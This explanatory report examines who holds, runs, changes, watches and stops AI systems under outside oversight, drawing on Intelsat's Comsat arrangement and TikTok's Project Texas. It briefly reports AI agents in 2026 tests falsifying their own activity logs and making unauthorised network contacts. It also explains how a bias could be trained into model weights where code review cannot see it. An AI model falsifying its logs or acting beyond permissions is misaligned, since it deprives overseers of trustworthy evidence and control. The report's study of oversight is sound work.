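# Who operates AI systems during a supervised transition period

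## Who holds, runs and watches an AI system

The company that trains a large AI model usually also stores it, runs it for customers and decides what to change in the next version. Governments, courts and independent evaluators have begun to gain some authority over that work through orders, contracts or voluntary agreements. This leaves open who runs a model once an outside body has authority over it. People go on using the model, so somebody has to keep the machines working, read the error reports and decide what to do when the model misbehaves.

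The *developer* is the organisation that built the AI system and employs the people who understand it. The *operator* is whoever runs the system day to day, whether or not they built or own it. An *overseer* is a body outside the developer, such as a ministry or a court, with some authority or right to check, restrict or stop the system. The *transition period* begins when an overseer first gains authority over a system and ends when the parties have settled who controls what. At the start of this period, the developer and operator are normally the same company.

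As far as the public record shows, no developer has yet run a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its time) for outside overseers who fully controlled it. The evidence comes from partial cases, in which an overseer gained one or two powers, and from older technologies.

### Six powers

"Control" is too broad a word for what changes hands. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might take control of AI companies, reaches the preliminary conclusion that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and finds no structure that connects the people who have them. To describe who operates a system, a finer division into six powers works better: holding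 the model, running it, changing it, deciding who may use it, watching it and stopping it.

Holding a model means having the files that contain its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original, which is why theft matters so much. No order can bring weights back once they are public. In November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was setting up new computing systems to protect its weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

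Running the model takes a *computing cluster*, a large set of specialised chips wired together in a data centre, plus electricity, software and on-call engineers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, estimates that a government could transfer existing data-centre capacity to another company within weeks, if that company can make it work. New chip orders take months or years.

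Changing a model covers further training, new standing instructions, new filters and replacement by a later version. An organisation can run a model and still need someone else to change it. In a hypothetical scenario by jhallard, a defence ministry obtains a model on its own terms, then finds that it refuses certain military tasks. The refusals come from the weights, not from a filter the ministry could remove, so it has to go back to the developer for a new version, which takes twice the usual time.

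The power to decide who may use a model can also shift without a change in who runs it. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still ran their new models, but the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

Watching an AI system depends largely on *logs*, a computer system's records of the requests it received, the model's answers, and which outside machines its programs contacted and when. Whoever keeps the logs controls much of the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to keep raw logs and timestamps. They also want a separate monitoring system to record the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, because agents in OpenAI's tests in 2026 falsified their own activity logs. Overseers need more than logs.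 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also ask for access to the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An *embedded assessor*, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access to systems or staff, has so far gained a share only in watching. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had said who outside the company can stop anything.

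An overseer that can order a shutdown but does not run the AI system needs the operator's cooperation even to switch it off. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company then said it would disable both for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The government supplied the legal force but relied on Anthropic to disable the models.

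We describe every case from Intelsat, the satellite network of the 1960s, onwards by stating who had each of these six powers, who could take it away, and whether anybody did.

### Four answers to the Tuesday question

**The developer keeps running the system**, while the overseer watches and can intervene. This is called *supervised operation*, and the argument for it is based on what the developer's staff know. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that the leading providers often know more than anyone downstream about how to test their models, how capability grows with scale and which signs point to catastrophic risk. According to jhallard, much of that knowledge is tacit and lies in the judgement of particular people, so no order can seize it, and those people can resign. Meta hired researchers away from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but in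 early 2026 jhallard still did not count it among the top American laboratories.

This argument is stronger for changing a model than for running one. In jhallard's scenario, the ministry gets the existing model on the terms it dictates but falls behind, because rivals have better models within a quarter. An overseer that mainly wants a steady service for six months can accept that. The dependence on staff may also shrink. jhallard concedes that a company with 15 executives and automated research would be far easier to direct than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. There is some sign of a shift toward automated research. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as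 a year before, and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI itself.

The objection to the developer is that it has an interest in the result. It earns money from the system and holds the evidence on whether the system is safe. Brundage and colleagues warn against companies "checking their own homework" and sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Aviation has already suffered from this mistake. The regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

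**The overseer runs it.** This removes the developer's conflict of interest and gives the overseer control of the logs. American planners made a similar judgment about atomic plants in 1946, when they decided that inspecting other people's plants would not be enough. But although a government can install new management, as jhallard points out, it cannot make a researcher stay or try hard. Even if every engineer stayed, nobody would be watching the overseer, which would now have its own failures to hide and its own uses for the model.

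**A third party runs it.** An independent operator has no stake in the developer's past decisions, and the overseer can replace it. But few organisations can run a frontier model, and the obvious candidates are the developer's competitors. A competitor could immediately use extra chips, but it would have more trouble using improvements that depend on the developer's design, and the developer's tacit knowledge would not transfer at all. Every handover also creates another place where someone can steal the weights.

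**Nobody runs it.** Switching a system off takes the least expertise and buys time for checking. Port cities once made ships wait forty days outside the harbour because nobody could tell quickly whether they carried disease. While the system is off, everyone who relies on it loses the service, and the developer loses ground to its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called even a six-week delay in training one model "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Someone also still holds the model's weights and must guard them.

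An overseer may use several of these in turn. The export controls on the two Anthropic models ended on 30 June 2026, eighteen days after they began, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

### When hiding a problem pays

A small model shows what the conflict of interest turns on. Suppose the operator finds a problem that the overseer would want to know about. Hiding it brings the operator a gain *g* over disclosing it, for instance because a launch stays on schedule. The overseer discovers the problem with probability *p*. Having discovered it, the overseer imposes a sanction with probability *q*, and the sanction costs the operator *F*. The expected loss from hiding is therefore *p* × *q* × *F*, and an operator that weighs nothing else hides the problem when

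*g* > *p* × *q* × *F*.

The ideas here come from the economics of crime. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) treated both the chance that an offender is caught and convicted and the size of the punishment as society's choices, made partly through spending on police and courts.

The numbers below are invented. They set *g* at 10 and *F* at 100 throughout.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Expected loss | Cheaper course for the operator |
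|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer has its own evidence and a replacement operator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | Disclose |
| Operator controls the evidence | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | No difference |
| Overseer has no replacement operator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | Disclose |
| Operator controls the evidence and has no replacement | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 | Hide |

With these numbers, hiding is the more advantageous course only when a developer has both weaknesses, and one that runs its own system under supervision is likely to have both.

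The 737 MAX roughly illustrates *p*, while Credit Suisse is the better example of *q*. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank, had voiced concerns for years and used many of its tools, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. In the last row, the penalty *F* would have to rise above about 167 before disclosure became the better choice. But a heavier penalty may achieve little if the overseer needs the service to continue, because the overseer may be unwilling to ruin the only organisation able to provide it. Raising *F* would then lower *q*, and the product might hardly change.

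The overseer could also be lenient when the operator reports its own problems. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to this kind of model and found that it saves enforcement effort, because the authority need not detect those who come forward, and that it replaces an uncertain sanction with a certain one. In the top row of the table, the overseer could penalize the operator by up to 15 for a self-reported problem without making hiding it the better option. In the bottom row, even a complete amnesty fails because hiding the problem still leaves the operator 4 better off than reporting it.

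The model leaves out a good deal. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) lists extensions that the basic theory needs, including errors, imperfect knowledge of the odds, repeat offenders and social norms. Honest error matters most here. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A company that has not understood a problem is not hiding it, and a larger *F* would not have shortened those two months, except perhaps by leading OpenAI to pay for more people to look.

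An operator is also made up of people with different interests. An engineer with nothing to gain from the launch may report the problem whatever management prefers, which raises *p*. Staff are more willing to do this when they risk little by it, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would give objectors' names to the outside supervisor but keep them out of the public summary. They would also judge a decision by whether the warning got a written answer rather than by how it turned out, since a sound decision can still end badly.

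### Taking over and handing back

The low value of *q* in the table comes from having no replacement. A *step-in right* is meant to supply one by entitling the overseer to take over operation, or hand it to someone else, once stated conditions hold. This goes further than a power to stop, such as that of the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid an act but could not run anything. The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for AI companies would also operate nothing, but it could halt a training run above a set amount of computing power, the release of a model above a stated capability level, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

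To work in practice, a step-in right needs a replacement operator already chosen, access to the weights, a cluster to run them on, the logs, and terms that give the developer's staff a reason to stay for a while. It also needs a trigger that people outside the company can check. The United States had no such trigger in October 2026. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argued that no agency clearly had the job of checking whether AI companies kept their commitments, and that no threshold marked when a company had failed to. Without a threshold, an overseer can step in arbitrarily or fail to step in at all.

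An *exit condition* is the date, test or decision that ends the transition period. Much depends on who applies it. In Anthropic's delay of November 2026, the operator did. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, WPXI reported. An operator that judges its own progress may end the period too early, while an overseer that has grown used to its new powers has little reason to end it. For emergency stops, Rosenbacke and colleagues would set a short fixed term that only an independent body could extend, and would give the company a fast right of appeal.

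## Intelsat: an American company runs an international system, 1964 to 1979

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a worldwide network of communications satellites. Comsat, a private American company, ran the network for about fifteen years. Intelsat then took over on a schedule its members had set by treaty. The case therefore has an operator, an overseer and an exit condition that did not depend on the operator's judgement.

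*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning one AI model, or several working together, that can match the best people at practically every kind of economically valuable mental work. Earlier writers on such a project mostly looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The Manhattan Project was military and CERN is scientific, but MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to use AGI mainly for business. Satellite communication was also a business, and governments cared a great deal about who controlled it. The paper leaves open whether an international AGI project is a good idea at all.

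### A company with two jobs

In 1961 the Kennedy administration wanted a quick victory in the space race, and the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in communications satellites. AT&T carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, and without government action it would probably have built its own satellite system for the busy routes between rich countries. Officials disagreed about what to do instead. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department worried about monopoly.

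The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with a public mandate to set up a global satellite system together with other countries. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the general public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

In August 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia concluded two linked agreements, later published in Britain as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966). Governments signed the first agreement. Each government then either signed the second, which covered money and contracts, or named a telecommunications body to sign it. The Postmaster General signed the second agreement for Britain, the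 federal post office for West Germany and Comsat for the United States.

That gave Comsat a seat on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, which oversaw the system, and the largest block of votes there. Article VIII also made Comsat the manager, responsible for designing, building, operating and maintaining the satellites under the committee's policies. Comsat therefore cast most of the votes on its own instructions. It operated the satellites but mostly didn't develop them, since it bought them from manufacturers such as Hughes Aircraft.

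### How the votes worked

Each member had votes equal to its *quota*, the percentage of the costs it paid. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which favoured the United States because of Hawaii and Guam.

MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1% at the start, but the annex to the treaty lists 61.0%, and the annex must be right. Later members could take a total of at most 17%, which would shrink every founder's quota in proportion. The American share could therefore fall from 61.0% to 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6%, close to the 50.5% minimum that MacAskill and Hadshar give. Had it started at 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%, which is less than a majority.

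Ordinary decisions took a simple majority, so Comsat, which cast the United States' 61 percent of the vote, could pass or defeat them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed a larger majority, including the type of satellite, the main budget headings, large contracts, launches and Comsat's own fee as manager. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points, which meant a total of at least 73.5 percent. The other members together had 39 percent, so none of these decisions could pass without Comsat, but Comsat also needed the support of some of its partners.

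Suppose that in 1964 Comsat recommends a large contract for the first satellites and every European member votes against it. Canada has 3.75 points, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. Together with Comsat they reach 69.5, four points short, and the contract stalls. After sixty days, however, decisions on contracts, budgets, launches and the choice of satellite type need only 8.5 points beyond Comsat's own. Canada, Australia and Japan together have exactly 8.5, so the contract goes through. Britain's support alone would not be enough, because its quota is 8.4. Europe could delay such a decision but could not block it for good. American negotiators had insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans.

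The sixty-day rule covered only the first satellites and the work needed for basic global coverage. It did not apply to later improvements, or to Comsat's fee, which the partners could hold up indefinitely. The 8.5-point requirement was also fixed, while the quotas could change. If newcomers had taken their full 17%, the three countries would have had about 7.1 points together, and Comsat would have needed a fourth ally.

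In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Unanimity is limited evidence that members agreed, because a member that knew it would lose in sixty days had good reason to settle sooner.

The 1964 agreements divided the six powers as follows.

| Power | Who had it | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the satellites | The members jointly, in proportion to their quotas | The committee could suspend a member that stopped paying |
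| Running them | Comsat | Nothing short of a new treaty could remove it |
| Changing the system | Comsat proposed, the committee decided, manufacturers built | Comsat needed 12.5 points beyond its own, or 8.5 after sixty days in the early phases |
| Deciding who may use it | The committee, which approved every ground station | General standards needed the extra 12.5 points, but single approvals did not |
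| Watching it | The committee, from Comsat's accounts and reports | Comsat had to supply any information a representative needed for the job |
| Stopping it | The committee, by simple majority | Comsat had that majority itself |

The partners owned their own ground stations, so they would notice a failing satellite without waiting for Comsat to report it, and they could inspect Comsat's books. But they had no sanction or step-in right, because the agreement named Comsat as manager and had no article for dismissing it.

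### The complaint about the double role

The contract rules show why the partners minded. Comsat invited bids from firms that the members had nominated. It normally chose the winner itself for contracts of up to $500,000, although above $125,000 it had to follow the committee's tendering conditions. For larger contracts, it evaluated the bids and recommended one to the committee for approval, then voted on its own recommendation as a committee member. Price, quality and delivery were the first criteria. Comsat had to try to spread the work among member countries only when bids were comparable, and because it did so roughly in proportion to their quotas, the largest share would still go to American firms.

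European manufacturers were far behind in any case. The first European communications satellite, the Franco-German Symphonie, did not fly until 1974. An article in Radical Software, an American magazine of the 1970s, named Hughes as Comsat's largest contractor and the developer of the first, second and fourth generations of Intelsat satellites. It listed RCA, General Electric and Lockheed among the other firms that had gained. The article attacked private ownership of satellites altogether, and its list of American firms does not prove that Comsat ever preferred a worse bid. But the partners would have had trouble ruling that out, because Comsat judged the bids and also had the most votes on the result.

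One safeguard resembled an embedded assessor. The committee could choose technicians from the members' nominees to help assess designs and equipment specifications, but Comsat had to agree to each choice.

By 1969 Intelsat had 69 members, and talks began on a permanent treaty. Abbott Washburn, who became head of the American delegation during the talks, said in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" and that the central issue was whether and how to make it international. The other delegations wanted Intelsat's own staff to take control sooner than the Americans did, and they argued about how large that staff should be. Seavey said to him that developing countries also wanted more say over policy and purchasing. Washburn had negotiated against these governments, so he had little reason to exaggerate their grievance.

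In Comsat's defense, the American proposal of October 1967, in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, argued that the main test of Intelsat was whether it gave members good service at low cost, and that Intelsat had passed. It proposed keeping Comsat as manager for continuity and its accumulated experience. As concessions, it offered to limit each member to 50% of the votes, have the manager employ qualified people from other countries, and let the members replace the manager.

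The last concession was worth little. The governing body would have had to propose a new manager by two-thirds of its votes, and an assembly of members would then have had to approve the change, with members holding two-thirds of all investment in favor. The United States had enough votes and investment to block a change at either stage, so Comsat could not have been replaced without its own government's consent and, very likely, its own vote.

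Comsat's record as manager was good, with some qualifications. The first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, eight months after the agreements were signed, but Comsat had ordered it before they existed. The network covered all continents in 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing, but the treaty's target for basic global coverage was late 1967. In an anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978) claimed to have gone far beyond its duties under the 1962 Act. Nobody can say whether another manager would have done better, because Comsat had been the only one.

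### What ended in 1976 and what ended in 1979

The members had agreed in 1964 to aim for a permanent treaty by 1 January 1970, but it did not come into force until 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*. The interim agreement stayed in effect until then, so Comsat managed the system on the old terms for three more years. That suited the Americans, whose negotiators had wanted to extend the interim period for as long as possible while their technological lead lasted.

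The permanent treaty, known as the definitive agreements, capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much of the system the United States used, so Comsat no longer had a majority of its own. The treaty also included a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the United States had opposed, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat.

Some accounts date the end of Comsat's management to 1976 and others to 1979. The treaty's text explains both dates (*Article XII*, from JAXA, the Japanese space agency).

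- **From February 1973** Comsat worked under a contract and answered directly to Intelsat's new Board of Governors. A Secretary General reported to the board on its performance and could sit in on major contract negotiations, but could not take part in them or supervise Comsat.
- **By 31 December 1976** a Director General had to take office, with responsibility for all management, including the supervision of Comsat.
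- **In February 1979**, at the end of the treaty's sixth year, Comsat's contract ran out and the permanent arrangements had to be fully in place.

So in 1976 Comsat lost its direct line to the board, but it went on managing the satellites until 1979.

The treaty also set deadlines for planning the permanent management. The board had to start a study within a year, drawing on reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world, and make recommendations within four years. The member governments had to adopt a structure within five. Comsat could influence the study through its votes on the board, but its contract would expire whether or not it thought its successor was ready. Delay had kept Comsat in place during the interim period, but after 1973 it only left the successor less time to prepare.

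Washburn thought Comsat accepted all this because it saw the membership growing and knew its own share of the traffic would shrink anyway. Comsat also expected to keep some of the work. He recalled that once Intelsat took over, it was to contract operating duties back out as far as practicable.

### Who would run an Intelsat for AGI?

MacAskill turned the analogy into a design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), one of several plans for putting AI under international control. Forethought, the research organisation that published the earlier paper, published this one too. He calls the design a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

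The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the shares and votes, enough to decide most questions alone. The other eight would have 15% of the shares between them. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so if all 100 points counted, the United States would need about 14.7 beyond its own, slightly more than the 12.5 that Comsat needed.

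The main text also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves this rule out. Later members could buy a further 23% of the shares, which would carry votes. Without the founders' rule, the United States could pass a major decision with the support of those members alone, much as it could once outvote the Europeans with the help of Canada, Australia and Japan.

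The draft treaty has one sentence on management, under which the project contracts one or more companies to develop AGI. The main text gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Choosing the company and deploying a model would both be major decisions. Forethought leaves open how long a contract would last, how the members could replace the company, who would operate the data centres and who would serve the finished model to users. Intelsat's negotiators spent much of their 27 months on these questions.

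The design is far more specific about who would hold the model's weights and who could stop the system. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and unlocking them would take at least two-thirds of the founders. Intelsat's partners never had such strong controls. But the encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, because a computer needs usable weights to answer a request or continue training. While the company runs the model, it has those weights on its machines, unless special hardware keeps them from its staff.

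The design improves on Intelsat in one respect. Companies could buy shares but not votes, so the contractor, unlike Comsat, could not vote on decisions about itself. The contractor's home government could still protect it. An American developer would need US consent to get the contract, and the United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any major decision to give the contract to someone else.

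The analogy is weakest on replacing the operator. When Comsat left, Hughes and the other manufacturers could keep selling satellites to Intelsat. An AI developer does the work of both Comsat and Hughes, so removing it as operator may also mean losing the people who know how to build the next model. A removed developer might also keep a copy of the model, whereas the satellites simply stayed with their owners when Comsat's contract ended. A dangerous flaw in a model may also be harder for outsiders to detect than a broken satellite, which is obvious at every ground station that depends on it, because the flaw may show up only in logs or tests that the developer controls.

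MacAskill and Hadshar name other differences. AGI would matter more to armed forces, and governments have been less involved in building it than they were in building satellites. America's allies would have more bargaining power, because the chip supply depends on companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. This might get the allies better terms, but it could also make the talks take longer. The 1964 deal was quick partly because the Europeans knew they could not build a rival system.

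Timing may be the hardest part of the Intelsat model to carry over to an AGI project. In 1964 the Americans gave up later influence in exchange for control of the early choices, above all the type of satellite. Their partners could wait, since they would still be using the network decades later on fairer terms. The AGI draft is also an interim treaty, and its members would have until five years after the development of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, to make permanent arrangements. The partners would be in the weaker position while the project built AGI and decided how to use it, which is when their votes would matter most.

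## TikTok: ByteDance's recommendation algorithm under American supervision

TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the machine-learning system that chooses which videos each user sees, changes constantly, and users cannot tell whether its choices are being manipulated. An Intelsat satellite, by contrast, changed little in orbit, and the partners could tell from their own ground stations whether it worked. From 2019, the US government tried to decide whether ByteDance, the Chinese company that develops the algorithm, could keep developing it for Americans if someone else ran and inspected it. TikTok submitted the final version of a detailed plan for supervised operation in August 2022, but the government rejected it. In 2025 the government approved a partial sale that kept much of that plan.

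Although TikTok's recommendation algorithm is not a frontier AI model, the dispute over it produced sworn statements, a draft agreement and two court judgments on whether an overseer can safely leave a learning system with a developer it does not trust.

### How the algorithm chooses, and what the government feared

*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington's decision on TikTok's challenge to the law that forced the sale, describes how the app works. The recommendation engine first picks a pool of candidate videos for a user. Machine-learning models then score each video by how much it is likely to appeal to that user, based on the user's past behaviour and the information attached to the video, and the engine ranks them. Staff can also override the engine by promoting some videos, which TikTok calls "heating", and holding others back, or "filtering". Moderation,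 which is partly automated, deals with videos that may break the rules.

A small change in the scores could steer what people see. Suppose the models give a 62% chance that a user will watch a protest video to the end and a 60% chance for a dance video (the numbers are invented). The protest video ranks first. If somebody marks down every protest video by 5%, its score drops to 58.9% and the dance video ranks above it, without the user noticing. Somebody could write that markdown into the code, where a careful reader might find it. They could also train the models on examples in which protest videos did badly, which would put the bias in the learned weights rather than in any line of code.

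About 170 million Americans used TikTok every month, and the US government feared that China would collect their data. Chinese laws of 2015 and 2017 require companies to support the security authorities and to give the state full access to their data. The US government also feared that China would secretly have ByteDance manipulate what Americans saw.

The evidence for the second fear was indirect. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence of China making TikTok manipulate content in the United States. But it said that ByteDance and TikTok had acted on Chinese demands to censor content in other countries, and the D.C. Circuit found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction. The judges mentioned two explanations for the lack of American evidence. China might not have tried yet, or the government might be unable to see it,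 and an overseer that cannot watch a system has trouble telling which is true.

### Project Texas

The dispute arose from a 2017 deal in which ByteDance merged one of its subsidiaries with Musical.ly, a video app with American users. ByteDance relaunched TikTok in the United States the next year. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agency heads that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, investigated the purchase. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell whatever it used to run TikTok in the country. The order also authorised CFIUS to impose measures on TikTok's operations until the sale was complete, so the transition period had begun, at least formally.

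ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court put the case on hold while the two sides looked for an alternative. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15 email exchanges in these talks. The talks produced a draft National Security Agreement, the main part of a plan generally known as Project Texas. The last version, dated 23 August 2022, is in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), the collected documents of the later case.

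The plan's first step was to create a separate American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), to run the service for American users. The government would approve its senior managers, including the chief executive, the technology chief, the general counsel and the heads of security. USDS would still belong to TikTok's American company and, through it, to ByteDance. However, the draft said that USDS and its staff would not count as "affiliates" of ByteDance, so the restrictions on ByteDance would not apply to them.

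Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company, would host the American version of the algorithm on its machines, where USDS would put it into service. ByteDance's engineers would continue to write the *source code*, the human-readable instructions for the algorithm. ByteDance would also set up "dedicated transparency centers", physical sites in approved countries where USDS, Oracle and other outside parties could inspect that code. ByteDance would therefore keep the power to change the algorithm, but Oracle and USDS could examine each change before it reached American users.

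The draft then sorted the data into three tiers.

- **Protected data** covered personal information such as usernames, passwords and private content. ByteDance could see it only under limited-access rules.
- **Excepted data** could go to ByteDance. It included engineering and business statistics, data that paid creators agreed to share, and records of purchases through the app, which only USDS could keep after a year unless an order still needed them. It also included scrambled usernames and phone numbers, which TikTok needed to tell whether a user belonged on the American system.
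- **Public data**, meaning whatever users could generally see or had chosen to make public, could also go to ByteDance.

Finally, the government could order TikTok to suspend the American service in certain circumstances. TikTok called this a "kill switch" and said the government could use it if the company put unreviewed code into service or broke the rules on protected data. The power to decide who may use the system has no close equivalent here, since anyone could open an account. The nearest is the power to decide which videos people may post and which ones TikTok promotes. According to TikTok, USDS had to approve every decision to promote or demote a video in the United States, but TikTok's own head of operations approved the rules for moderators.

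Project Texas involved more supervision than Comsat faced. Intelsat's partners could read Comsat's accounts but had no right to suspend its service if Comsat objected. Under Project Texas, TikTok offered to have every change inspected and agreed in advance to a sanction.

### Why the government said no

The government rejected the plan anyway, and a senior official who had taken part in the talks explained why in court. Three of the reasons closely match the hiding model in the first section, and amount to saying that *p*, the chance of discovery, was too low. The official said the United States could not see enough of what the Chinese side was doing, so it could not monitor whether ByteDance kept the agreement, and therefore could not deter ByteDance from breaking it.

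TikTok based its answer on *F*, the size of the sanction. Its witness said that no CFIUS agreement had ever included a unilateral remedy that large. The government replied that it could impose only a temporary stop, and only on listed grounds, not whenever its intelligence agencies saw a danger.

The model does not account for a further problem the US government faced, which is that a company under orders from its own government may not be free to weigh gains against losses. The US government predicted that USDS staff would comply with ByteDance's demands even if they knew that Chinese officials were behind them. It also pointed to ByteDance's internal Communist Party committee, which in 2022 had at least 138 members at the Beijing office, including senior managers.

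TikTok cited the 180-day deadline that the draft set for Oracle's first review of the code, and its witness said Oracle could speed up the work with standard industry methods. The government did not dispute either point. After long technical talks with Oracle, however, it doubted that the review would be good enough, even with Oracle's considerable resources. It also argued that China could exert influence through the app's commercial features even if inspectors checked every line of code, because the code would not reveal that influence.

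A deadline in a contract is weak evidence that anyone can do the work well in that time. The first review would also have been only the start, because TikTok said that engineers around the world, including in China, "continually" developed the algorithm. The two sides argued about how fast inspectors could read the source code, but reading it shows only how the models are trained and how the scores are combined. To find a bias that the models picked up from their training examples, an inspector has to test the finished models or examine the examples.

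The government's remaining reasons, which it called the most fundamental, were that some American data would still have gone to China and that ByteDance executives would still have directed TikTok's American business and stayed in close contact with its managers. TikTok's own witnesses supplied much of the evidence for this. They said that under the agreement ByteDance would remain "completely in control" of developing the source code, including the recommendation engine. They also said that the American app was "highly integrated" with the global one, and that cutting off data sharing would make TikTok uncompetitive. TikTok used this testimony to argue that a sale would not work, but it also showed how much the new operator would depend on ByteDance.

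TikTok carried out some of the measures voluntarily, without a signed agreement, which gave the plan a partial trial. It moved the American app to Oracle's cloud, and said that USDS and Oracle reviewed ByteDance's updates and that Oracle had full access to the source code. A government witness cited reporting by Forbes that ByteDance employees had misused American data even after USDS existed, and that recordings of meetings suggested ByteDance kept considerable influence over USDS. Former employees said that staff shared American data on internal systems that colleagues in China could read. These reports are second-hand, and the D.C. Circuit said that its decision did not depend on the press reports. They also describe a voluntary version of the plan, without government-approved managers or the kill switch. But they concern the barrier between USDS and ByteDance, which the whole plan relied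 on.

In the end, the government said, the agreement would have required it to trust ByteDance, and it did not.

### What the courts decided about supervision

Congress then passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business. President Biden signed it on 24 April 2024, and its prohibitions were to take effect 270 days later, on 19 January 2025. TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment because supervision under Project Texas would have worked and restricted speech less.

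The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument on 6 December 2024. It accepted that the proposed agreement would have reduced the danger somewhat. But TikTok had to show that the agreement would serve the government's aims equally well, or almost as well, and the judges would not overrule the government's assessment of a risk to national security. They treated the disputes over the code review, the independence of USDS and the kill switch as disagreements about judgement, not fact. They wrote that the result would be the same even if they resolved every supposed factual dispute in TikTok's favour.

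The judgment is therefore weaker evidence against supervised operation than it may look. The court decided who was entitled to assess whether supervision would work. No judge heard Oracle's engineers explain how they would review the code, and no expert tested whether they could. The court had done much the same in a 2023 case about Chinese-controlled telephone companies, upholding the government's view that they were too untrustworthy for any supervision agreement, partly because the government could not reliably detect evasion.

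The court also objected to supervision on free-speech grounds unrelated to ByteDance, because the government would be able to suspend a major communications platform and would be involved in running it day to day. A sale would avoid this problem, since the new owners could show the same videos as before without government supervision. Giving the overseer stronger powers over TikTok might have better addressed the security objections, but it would have made the free-speech problem worse. The free-speech objection would be weaker for a system that writes software than for one that decides what 170 million people watch.

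On 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The justices recognised what TikTok meant to its users, but they called the security concerns about its data collection and foreign ties well supported. They left the choice between a sale and supervision to Congress, which "has determined that divestiture is necessary" (quoted in Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*).

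In the earlier case, TikTok said that 270 days was too short for a sale because the app and ByteDance were so closely integrated, a problem that could affect any plan to separate a system from its developer. The government did not rebut TikTok's claim, and the court answered only that ByteDance could sell later and that the prohibitions would then lift.

### A year without enforcement

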